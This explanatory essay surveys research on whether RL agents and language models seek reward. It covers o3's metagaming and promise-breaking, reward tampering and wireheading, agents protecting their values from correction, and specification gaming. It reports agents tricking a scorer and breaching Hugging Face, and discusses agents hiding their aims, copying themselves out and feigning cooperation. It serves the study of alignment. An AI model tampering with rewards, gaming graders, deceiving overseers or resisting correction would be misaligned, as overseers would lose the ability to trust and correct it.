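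The reasoning a model writes before it answers is suggestive but ambiguous evidence of whether it aims at reward. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined a part of o3's training that focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. They found that "metagaming", reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, became more common on tests of both capability and alignment. In one test, where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming increased steadily while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched more often for the program that would grade it.

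After safety training, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%. In an impossible coding task it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, and in a test of deliberate underperformance it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the model in the log test had changed its reasons or had just stopped writing them down. Not everyone accepts their interpretation of the transcripts, and *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* re-examines the transcripts with some scepticism.

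Tests that put reward in conflict with the instructions give better evidence. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which the model is told to give one kind of number, while a hint in the prompt indicates that another kind will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint (a copy saved late in training) followed the hint more often than the early one did, even when the hint was in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. When the prompt said that humans would review any case in which the model exploited the hint, the late checkpoint sometimes reasoned that this was a bluff. The test comes close to Turner's choice between reward and the task, although the model could only guess whether anything would really be rewarded.

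Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the model's beliefs directly by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader prefers, beliefs about the grader are affecting the model's choices. Because users prefer the other style, it is harder to explain this result as an attempt to please them.

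They first tried the method on models that they had trained to please a particular party. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests it failed to show that the model trained to please users favoured users over the grader. They then applied it to four checkpoints of o3 saved before its safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed much less. The growth was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

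Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish.

| o3 checkpoint | Breaks its promise if it has learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise if it has learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

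The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which would lower both figures. But both sets of documents discussed honesty, so this can't easily explain the gap.

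This is good evidence that these checkpoints represent a grader and that beliefs about it influence what they do. But it doesn't show what Turner denied, which is that a model would reliably prefer a higher reward signal to a completed task and try to influence the signal itself. In the promise test, the model gets its reward by completing the task, so it never has to choose between the two, and it doesn't try to alter the reward signal.

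Some evidence also comes from a model's internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its Claude Fable 5 model increasingly represented how exploitable its training tasks were. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation had been helping it earn reward in training.

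*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The investigators, from the evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that the agents had worked together for days to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats.

None of this evidence shows whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model that wanted to keep its present goals might try to score well so that its developers wouldn't retrain it. Højmark and colleagues' measure counts both cases as reward-seeking. One of the researchers behind the toy environment commented that, for the late o3 checkpoint, "we can't tell what it is". Questioning the model doesn't help much, because it reasons at length about what the questioner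 wants to hear.

Even a model that wants a high score for itself may want something narrower than "reward" suggests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that care only about the score for their next action, and others that care about the score for a whole episode. The two kinds usually behave the same way, but the first may be less likely to try to take control from people, because it has less to gain from a long plan.

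## Will the agent tamper with its reward, or protect its values from change?

An agent that can affect the process that produces its reward can score highly by changing that process instead of doing the task, which is called reward tampering. Wireheading, where the agent takes control of the reward signal itself, takes its name from a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains and neglected to eat. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a software example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves in the game. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

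Whether an agent would take such an opportunity depends on how it scores the plan. Suppose the can-collecting robot earns a reward of 1 per step by picking up cans, with γ at 0.9, so continuing to collect them is worth 10. It could instead spend one step reprogramming the computer that counts the cans. The computer would then issue a reward of 5 at every later step while the robot collected nothing.

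| How the planner scores the future | Collecting cans | Taking over the computer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the reward signals it expects to receive | 10 | 45 | Takes over |
| Applies its present reward model to the imagined events | 10 | 0 | Collects cans |
| Predicts one step, then uses its present value function | 10 | 9 | Collects cans |

The planner that predicts signals is right that those signals would arrive. The planner with the reward model has learned that a can is worth 1, and it predicts a future without cans.

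The value-guided planner rejects the plan only narrowly. Its value function was not trained on states where the computer has been reprogrammed, so I have assumed that it assigns such a state 10, the same value as standing anywhere else in the office. The takeover then scores lower only because it wastes a step. If the value function assigned that state more than about 11.1, the robot would take over the computer.

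The reward model doesn't reliably prevent tampering either. Every reward so far has come with both a can and a number from the computer. A model that learned "1 per can" and one that learned "whatever number the computer issues" fit this experience equally well, but the second predicts a stream of 5s after the takeover. An agent that plans with the second model behaves just like the planner that predicts signals.

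### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives a formal argument that a reward maximiser will tamper with its reward. Its agents are based on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable world consistent with its experience. Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can change anything the agent is about to observe.

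Since the reward is part of what the agent observes, the agent can have the box replace it with 1, the highest possible reward. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

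P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists. If it earns 0.9, the agent needs to be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

An agent with a goal also uses the box if it judges success by its observations, because it can fake the ones that count as success. Of the four agents they discuss, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since faked observations would teach it nothing about the real world.

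A wireheading agent may still act to protect its program from change. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program, the best reward-maximising agent behaved, under simplified conditions, exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Once the agent can give itself the maximum reward at every step, the only remaining threat to its reward is a change to its program.

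*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) tested a reward maximiser in a small simulation. The agent could go to any of 20 states, each combining one of five ordinary conditions with one of four treatments of the reward: leaving it alone, reversing its sign, fixing it at −3 or fixing it at 3. The agent always chose a state that fixed the reward at 3. A second agent used rewards to infer a utility function and could take only actions that passed a consistency test. Under most settings, the test allowed only states that left the reward alone, but the agent needed two such states to start from.

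This simulation checks the theory more than it provides evidence about learning agents. Both agents could choose their state directly, so neither had to find a way to tamper using a learned model of a complicated world.

### Scoring the future with today's function

In 2011, Daniel Dewey described observation-utility agents, which avoid part of the problem. Such an agent applies its own utility function to its history of actions and observations, instead of adding up a signal from outside. It gains nothing by planning to rewrite the function, because it scores that plan with its current function, which doesn't give a high score to an office full of uncollected cans even if the rewritten one would.

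This was Abram Demski's reason for wanting a planner to compute its reward function directly. A planner that already has the function does not have to infer what to maximise. If it had to learn to predict a reward signal, it might conclude that the signal itself is the thing to maximise.

But an agent that holds the function can still give it false inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops driving after it finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent fails in the same way, by applying its intact test for success to faked observations.

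Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world rather than directly from its observations. He illustrates this with his dogs, whose happiness he cares about. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he evaluates this belief. A film that showed them playing wouldn't satisfy him, because he would know it was a film. Likewise, an agent that remembers switching on a delusion box knows that it can learn little about the world from what it now sees.

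Hibbard demonstrated this with two simple examples but didn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The designer also has to specify what to value before the agent has learned its model, for instance by describing a person in words and pictures. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent fails. A later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), adds that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading. Hibbard gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair.

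Training the world model further can also change what the agent tries to do. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and its model stores this belief as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, the model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that still reads the pair in the old order would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. A learned value function that takes its input from a world model has the same weakness unless the two are trained together.

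### How close is Byrnes's agent to this?

Steven Byrnes told Demski that his agent was still an observation-utility agent, or close to one. Its current value function serves as a utility function, though a messier one, and the reward function is more like an outside process that edits it. An agent like this has no automatic incentive to wirehead, but it could want to if its value function came to rate wireheading highly.

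Demski found this reasonable but called the situation "a big mess", because he couldn't see how designers could provide evidence that would eventually rule out the wireheading interpretation. Punishing the can robot for touching the computer wouldn't rule it out, for example, because the punishment arrives as a low number from the same computer. He was therefore reluctant to make reward the only kind of feedback.

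In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes distinguishes two drives that an agent might develop once it knows about its reward signal. With a weak wireheading drive, the agent wants more reward, other things equal. With a strong one, reward is all it cares about. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive, since they want to feel good but also care about other things. (He adds that pleasure may not be quite the same thing as the brain's reward signal.)

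Byrnes expects the same of machines, because whatever the agent is thinking about when it gets an unexpected reward receives the credit. The agent will sometimes be thinking about the reward signal, but often about food, a friend or the task. Blocking also preserves wants the agent acquired before it knew about the signal. Byrnes suggests that learning may favour simple patterns in what the agent senses over abstract ideas such as "my reward signal", though he is unsure how this works in the brain.

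A weak drive can still have a large effect. Suppose the robot adds a tenth of the expected signal to its score for cans. Collecting cans scores 10 + 1 = 11, and taking over the computer scores 0 + 4.5, so the robot leaves the computer alone. If the computer could issue 50 at every step, taking it over would score 45, and the robot would do it, even though it cares ten times as much about a can as about the signal that comes with it. Byrnes hopes that making agents cautious would prevent the worst results of a weak drive. He also suggests finding the concept of the reward signal in the agent's world model and fixing its desirability at neutral. He still thinks it is a bad idea to control a robot with a literal reward button, which the robot might or might not want to grab.

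### Trying it once

The value-guided robot had no particular reason to touch the computer, but it might do so by accident. Suppose the robot is standing next to the computer, which has a button that gives a reward of 5 per press. Going back to the cans takes a step and is worth 9. The robot's estimate for pressing starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway toward the new evidence.

After one accidental press, the evidence for pressing is 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 13.1, and the estimate rises to 6.55. That is still less than 9, so the robot goes back to its cans. After a second accident, the estimate is about 9.8, and the robot starts pressing on purpose. If it keeps pressing, the estimate climbs towards 50, the true value of pressing forever.

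A planner that relies on a reward model would also change. The model predicted no reward without a can, but the agent received 5, so if the model is still learning, it will begin to predict reward for pressing. Both planners avoided tampering at first only because they had no experience of it. The rats of 1954 likewise presumably had no interest in the bar before it first delivered current.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that advanced agents would intervene in the provision of their reward. An argument for this conclusion has to assume that the agent, besides being clever, considers the possibility that the signal itself, rather than success at the task, counts as reward. The agent also has to find out which is true, by experiment or reasoning, and be able to take control of the signal. Finally, it has to choose its actions by how much reward they will actually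 bring.

A very capable value-guided planner may meet the condition about ability but not the others. It may understand that pressing the button would produce reward, just as people understand that heroin would, and still give the thought of pressing it a low score. It then has no motive to run the experiment, because information about how to get more reward is useful only to an agent that wants more reward. It could still run the experiment out of curiosity if its designers built in a drive to explore. The arithmetic above shows what might happen then.

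An agent that can predict its own learning has a reason to avoid the button. It can foresee that after a few presses it would spend its life pressing, and by its present values that life is worth almost nothing because it contains no cans. Hibbard gives the same reason for not taking methamphetamine, which would stop him caring about his health and his wife, which he cares about now.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that an agent will wirehead if it judges wireheading by the utility function it would have afterwards, and refuse if it uses its current one. The essay calls this argument speculative and adds that the second kind of agent should take great care not to wirehead by accident.

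### Guarding present values

An agent is more likely to get what it wants if it keeps wanting it. So an agent that avoids pressing the button because that would change its values has the same reason to avoid letting its designers change them. Byrnes expects that an agent that understands its situation will, by default, sabotage the process that edits its desires as soon as it can.

For an agent that plans with its present values, this follows only if its world model includes the editing process and predicts what an edit would make the agent do later. Everitt and colleagues show how much depends on whether the planner uses that prediction, using a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function initially gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Visiting the user corrects it. Two other squares let the agent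 reverse either reward itself.

| How the agent plans | What the best agent of this kind does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later choices | Avoids the user and the two squares, and gathers rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and plans as if its later choices would also follow that function | Neither avoids the user nor touches the squares, and gathers diamonds |
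| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the function the designer intended | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

These results come from reasoning about ideal agents, not from training runs. Neither of the two agents that use their present reward function wants to wirehead, and they differ only in what they assume about their own later choices. The agent that foresees the change to its reward function protects the mistaken one, while the agent that ignores the change starts out wanting rocks but does nothing to prevent the correction.

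The results depend on assumptions that can fail in practice. One is that nobody else reacts to the reward function itself. If others can inspect it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Another is that the function scores what happens in the world, not its own state. For the agent that foresees changes, the results also assume that the reward function reveals nothing about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to see how the user responds.

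Many existing planners seem closer to the agent that ignores future changes. PlaNet and TD-MPC2 score a sequence of actions as if they would carry it out, and MuZero searches as if its present networks will guide its later moves. None of them models a training update halfway through the plan. Value functions are less clear-cut, because one trained on what really happens could pick up the effects of past corrections. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of Sarsa naturally account for such changes and that Q-learning naturally ignores them. Sarsa learns from the next action the agent actually takes, while Q-learning learns from the action with the highest estimated value.

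An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function makes no effort to protect it from the user, but also makes no effort to protect it from accidents or other people. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to let the user change the reward function or to protect it from these other changes.

A value-guided planner that does foresee changes to its values might even protect its factual mistakes. In an earlier example, an agent scored a worthless plan B at 4.05, because its value function overrated the final state, and a sound plan A at 1.9. Suppose an update would correct the error, and the agent knows it would then choose A. Its current value function scores A 2.15 lower than B, so it has reason to prevent the update. A person in this position would want to know the truth about plan B. The agent can want this only if it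 treats its values as estimates of something else, which an agent that just acts on its value function's outputs does not do.

### When would an agent accept correction?

People don't protect all their wants from change. Byrnes prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if this changed one day, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. His love for them is partly a wish that they do well in the future, which is less likely if he stops caring, whereas his taste in ice cream matters to him only while he has it. An agent whose wants are mostly about its present experience has less reason to resist changes to them than one with plans for the distant future.

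An agent may also want to be corrected. Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or even helps them. In Byrnes's scheme, an agent would want correction if its learning rule gave a high value to the thought of the learning rule continuing undisturbed. The same tendency to preserve what it wants would then lead the agent to protect the learning rule that edits its values. Byrnes thinks the right reward function might produce this desire, but suspects that designers would need tools for seeing inside the agent to make the rewards precise enough. With such tools, they could find the concept of undisturbed learning in the world model and set its value directly.

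A third possibility is that the agent is uncertain about what to want. Dewey also proposed value learners, which have a range of candidate utility functions and use experience to update the probability of each. Like the agent that went straight to the user, a value learner can welcome a correction as information. It doesn't want to keep its current best guess, because it wants whatever the right function turns out to favour.

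*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out that an agent that maximises a reward function while still learning it from a person can benefit by manipulating that person. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some agents have reason to influence which values they learn, and described an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason. Byrnes cites *Pitfalls* as an example of experts loosely describing RL agents as if they plan to maximise future reward. An agent that plans using its value function would manipulate its teacher only if its current values favoured the result. They easily could, since the teacher is usually pleased just before a reward arrives.

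Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for the grid, an agent that learns the intended function directly has no reason to influence the user's feedback except to make it more informative. But it could do that by forcefully interrogating the user. It may also ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative. The agent judges whether feedback is informative using assumptions about how feedback relates to the intended function. The designer has to supply those assumptions, because the agent never observes the intended function and so can't check them.

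As a remedy, they suggest combining two of the designs. The agent learns what the user intends but plans as if nobody will change the learning process, so it has no reason to stop the user from changing that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a fixed reward function. In the 2021 revision of the paper, they still listed the next step as turning such principles into practical algorithms and testing them where tampering is possible.

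## How far can a designer set the agent's aims by choosing the reward?

Designers usually shape an RL agent's wants indirectly, by choosing a reward function and a training environment, and training then produces the wants. AI safety researchers call it outer misalignment when the reward function favours something the designer didn't intend, and inner misalignment when the reward function is sound but the value function generalises wrongly from it.

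An agent trained on the boat-racing game Coast Runners is a well-known case of outer misalignment. The designers wanted it to finish the course quickly but gave it points for hitting targets along the way, so it learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets again. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are closer to inner misalignment, because touching the coin would still have earned them a reward.

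The rewards an agent receives after a harmful action can show whether the reward function or the value function was at fault. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) and the discussion below it, Steven Byrnes imagines an agent that is meant to improve its user's fitness and locks her up to make her exercise. If the agent keeps getting high rewards while she is locked up, the reward function is at fault. If it doesn't, the value function had overrated the plan, and TD learning will lower the plan's value until the agent lets her go.

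Some failures fit neither category. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent could become fixated on its feedback mechanism even if the reward function contained no mistake, because tampering with that mechanism can bring high reward under any reward function.

### When correction comes too late

Byrnes expects inner misalignment to correct itself in most cases if the agent keeps learning, because the agent lowers the value it assigns to an overrated plan after trying it. He makes exceptions for situations the agent deliberately avoids and for actions it can't undo.

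Suppose the value function assigns 10 to a plan to rewrite the reward function, and the original reward function would give −20 for carrying it out. The agent rewrites the function, and the new version gives 20. Ignoring later rewards, the TD error is 20 − 10 = 10, so the value of the plan goes up. If the agent instead copies itself to an outside computer, the reward function may well give −20, and the agent in the laboratory will learn not to do this again, but the copy will already be on the outside computer with the old values.

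Designers can correct mistakes through what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train the agent and watch what it does. If they don't like it, they switch the agent off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. He thinks this works well now and will keep working for some time. It stops working when an agent with unwanted aims plans well enough to foresee being switched off and work around it. Such an agent might hide its aims, so the designers would see nothing to fix. There could be warning signs first, such as clumsy attempts at concealment, but Byrnes expects developers to train those away and think they have solved the problem.

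### A reward that users can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, one of the creators of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, sketched a way to steer such agents. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with much less human data than language models use. Designers could reward many measurable quantities, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption and heart rate. But an agent that pursued just one of them wouldn't do whatever its user wanted.

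Silver and Sutton propose making the reward function itself adaptable. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep and number of steps. If she asks for help with Spanish, it might be her exam results. She also reports how satisfied she is, and these reports adjust the network, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of independent learning. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals as the lower-level goal.

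Suppose the reward is 0.5 for every thousand steps on the user's fitness tracker plus 1 for every hour of sleep. A good day with 8,000 steps and seven hours of sleep gives a reward of 11. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent attaches the tracker to a paint shaker. If the shaker registers 60,000 steps and the user sleeps the same seven hours, the reward is 37.

The user complains, and the network reduces the reward for a thousand steps to 0.1. The good day now earns 7.8 and the paint shaker earns 13. She complains again, and the network stops rewarding steps. The agent can then earn 16 by sedating her for sixteen hours, compared with 7 for a normal night. If the network stops rewarding sleep too, the agent has no reason to cheat but also no reason to help.

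Byrnes makes the same point about a network that combines a hundred signals. If every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. He calls the range of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". Adding the user's satisfaction as another signal gives the agent a reason to pressure or deceive her into giving good ratings.

The arithmetic is somewhat unfair to the proposal, because Silver and Sutton's network takes the agent's interactions as input as well as the totals, so it could learn to give no reward when the tracker is on a paint shaker. But it would learn this only after someone noticed the trick. For tricks that nobody has noticed, the designer is relying on the network to generalise correctly, so the reward function has its own inner misalignment problem.

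Byrnes's objection also has to explain how the reward shapes what the agent wants, since he denies that planning agents automatically maximise reward. The agent has never used a paint shaker, so no reward has made that plan attractive. But if its value function has learned to rate registered steps highly, the planner can find the paint shaker plan without having tried it. If the value function rates the user's exercise highly instead, the agent has no reason to use the paint shaker, but it might still want to force her to exercise.

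On a podcast, Silver discussed the standard example of an AI that covers the world with paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. He suggested that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, it would change course as soon as the paperclips began to cause distress. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes replied that an agent can also reduce signs of distress by altering the people who show them.

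In a comment below the post, a reader argued that companies will have to solve specification gaming anyway, because an agent that writes convincing but worthless papers isn't much use. Byrnes thought companies could get around the problem with a reward button that people press only once they are sure the work was good. For instance, an agent that has to earn money would get its reward after a waiting period and a check of the accounts. The agent could be very profitable and still want the button above all else, so the arrangement would last only until it could seize the button. Byrnes doubted that the method would work for AI safety research, where people often accept wrong arguments. The reader thought that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

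Another reader suggested Silver might argue in defence that developers will be able to keep improving their methods before any agent can do irreparable damage. This is probably the most important disagreement, and it depends on whether recoverable failures will teach people how to prevent unrecoverable ones.

### Rewarding the means instead of the end

User feedback may also fail to show why a user chose something, even if the agent never manipulates anyone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may hate it and eat them for her health. If health is her reason, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that wrongly concludes she likes vegetables will cook more of them.

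In RL terms, Alice's choice reflects the value of eating vegetables as well as the reward. An assistant that learns a reward function from her choices can mistake the value for reward. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that this mistake can be disastrous, even though rewarding an agent for making progress might seem harmless or even useful.

The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave has a 1 in 15 chance of success. When the agent succeeds, it reaches the means, where the reward is −1, and can either stay there or move on to the end. The end has a reward of 20, and then the agent returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step. An agent that always moves on takes 17 steps per round on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. An agent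 that reaches the means and stays there earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

The means has a low reward, but its value is high because the end is one step away. Its value is about 16.8 higher than the common state's, based on the formulas in the extended version of Marklund and colleagues' paper. Suppose the learned reward is 85% true reward and 15% value.

| | True reward | Value relative to the common state | Learned reward |
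|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| End | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| Average per step if the agent always moves on | 1.12 | | 1.26 |
| Average per step if the agent stays at the means | −1 | | 1.66 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward stays at the means forever. The end still has by far the highest learned reward, but the agent can reach it only once every 17 steps. With these numbers, the agent still behaves correctly when value makes up 10% of the mixture, but starts staying at the means at about 13%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst result if the end is rewarding enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

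They also show how a common method of learning rewards from human choices could produce such a mixture. A person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The method assumes that she adds up the rewards within each clip, but people plausibly also consider where each clip ends. If she does, and each clip shows a single step from the same starting point, the clips differ only in the value of the state they lead to. With unlimited data of this kind, the method learns the value function and uses it as the reward. Staying at the means would then score about 16.8 per step, and always moving on would score about 2.1. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

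The theorem about small shares applies only to this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real cases. They expect trouble when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in states that are promising but unrewarding. They point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward was high when it was about to succeed.

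They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients start by resisting a compulsion for a minute and build up to longer periods. If the therapist's learned reward is high for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Similarly, if a person wants an agent to shut down and the learned reward is high for steps towards shutdown, the agent may stay on to keep taking those steps.

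Rewarding progress isn't always a mistake. The shaping bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell is based on the change in potential from one state to the next, so an agent gains nothing by staying in the same state and is penalised for falling back. By contrast, the learned reward in the three-state example is high at every step the agent spends at the means. An earlier study by Knox and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss, found that learned rewards that score each action against the best one available also leave the best behaviour unchanged if the scores are exact. In practice, agents trained on approximate scores did poorly.

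### Too much updating or too little

Even a designer who avoids this mistake won't write a perfect reward function, so it matters how closely the agent's desires match it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes learning as sculpting an agent's desires. If learning continues, the value function fits the reward function more closely, including its flaws, and the agent learns to exploit them. He calls this over-sculpting. The obvious remedy is to stop updating the desires at some point while the world model keeps learning. A person can likewise learn that Kampala is the capital of Uganda without acquiring a new desire.

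But stopping learning leads to under-sculpting, where the agent's aims depend on what it happened to experience first. In the earlier example of two agents that ate candy, if their designer stops their learning early, one wants only candy, and the other wants candy and the reward signal equally. If learning continues and they also experience the signal alone, both will eventually want only the signal. A designer who wanted an agent that likes candy would have to stop its learning at the right time and also get the order of its experiences right.

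Statisticians also stop training early, so that a model learns the main pattern in its data before it fits the noise. Byrnes doubts that this would work for an agent's aims, because the intended aim may not be the simpler one. "Don't mislead people" doesn't seem simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require the agent to keep track of what people believe. He thinks the agent would learn the bad version first, because people's annoyance follows directly from catching the agent, so there would be no good time to stop training.

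Byrnes considers it a more serious problem that an aim may not extend sensibly to new situations. "Human flourishing" is a loose set of associations that usually go together. New technology or ideas can separate them, as when someone could make an unhappy religious fundamentalist happier by talking him out of his faith. People facing such a case keep consulting their innate reactions until they reach a view. An agent with a fixed desire for flourishing but without those reactions has only the associations to guide it. Byrnes thinks we underestimate the danger because "flourishing" is partly another word for "good", so it always seems to us to extend correctly.

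One reader replied that language models such as Claude already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using what they learned from human writing and later training. Byrnes thinks today's language models are basically fine in this respect because they learned by imitating people. He expects later systems to depend much more on RL, and perhaps not to learn by imitation at all. He also says cases from science fiction are more familiar than they look, since the internet is full of people's reactions to such stories.

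Another reader observed that an agent can have both problems at once, although the two terms suggest a good middle ground between them. The agent might exploit errors in its reward in familiar situations and also generalize its aims badly to new ones.

### Can a reward depend on what the agent is thinking?

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the world, as nearly all reward functions in the RL literature do. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that all behaviorist reward functions will eventually lead to agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. His reason is that a punishment for lying looks the same to the agent as a punishment for getting caught. He extends this claim to language models if their abilities come overwhelmingly from RL.

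Suppose a lie earns a reward of 3 and getting caught subtracts 10. If the designer's checks catch nine lies in ten, a lie earns −6 on average, so an agent that can't tell which lies will be caught should be honest. But if the agent can tell, an accurate value function will assign −7 to detectable lies and 3 to undetectable ones, and the agent will have reason to tell the undetectable ones. Raising the penalty to 100 wouldn't change this, because undetectable lies are never penalised.

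This argument is strong for an agent that keeps learning and gets away with enough lies to notice the pattern. It is weaker if the early punishments give the agent a general dislike of lying. The agent would then seldom lie and might never learn that some lies lead to reward, just as the agent that undervalued the walk through three rooms never took it again. Byrnes's claim that agents first learn to avoid getting caught answers this objection, but it is a conjecture about what is easy for learning algorithms to learn.

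To show that another outcome is possible, Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a button. Pressing it would get his spouse a bubble tea but destroy a planet of happy aliens whom nobody on Earth could ever meet, and nobody would ever know. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. In his view, human social instincts respond to what a person is thinking, so doing harm still feels bad when it is secret.

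Byrnes proposes a mechanism that also explains why the negative reward doesn't wear off. Suppose that seeing a friend in pain produces a reward of −1. If innate circuits could respond only to people who are present, thinking about her pain when she was away would produce a reward of 0, and one would gradually learn that the pain of absent friends doesn't matter. Byrnes suggests that the brain trains a predictor to recognise other people and their feelings, but only while somebody is there. At other times the predictor stops learning but still responds to thoughts and contributes to the reward. If it outputs −0.8 when the friend is away, it will keep doing so. This is a selective form of under-sculpting, since one part of the system stops learning in certain situations while the rest keeps learning.

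The strongest objection to this example is that people may behave well mainly for other reasons. One reader guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button as the offers got worse, and thought that fear of punishment and dependence on other people restrain us more than compassion does. Another pointed out that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it, so much of modern morality must come from culture and reasoning. Byrnes accepts that callousness is common and uses human kindness only as proof that a reward system can produce kindness. He replied that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to.

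A reward that depends on thoughts isn't automatically safe either. A curiosity reward, for example, depends on the agent's internal state, and Byrnes thinks it makes misalignment worse. An agent might also learn to have the same harmful thoughts in a form that the reward function doesn't detect. Byrnes sees something similar in people with compassion fatigue, who shut others out because feeling for them is too hard. He thinks designers need rewards that depend on thoughts if they use RL at all, but he doesn't claim to know one that would work.

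### Setting the aims directly

Designers could also bypass the reward function. In 2023, Byrnes proposed finding a concept such as human flourishing in the agent's world model and editing the critic to give it a very high value. Designers would then stop further updates to the agent's desires or, more realistically, make sure that this desire never faded and no other could rival it. John Wentworth made a similar suggestion in 2022, but he expected beliefs and desires to be mixed in one learned structure. Byrnes expects them to be separate, and that separation would make the editing easier.

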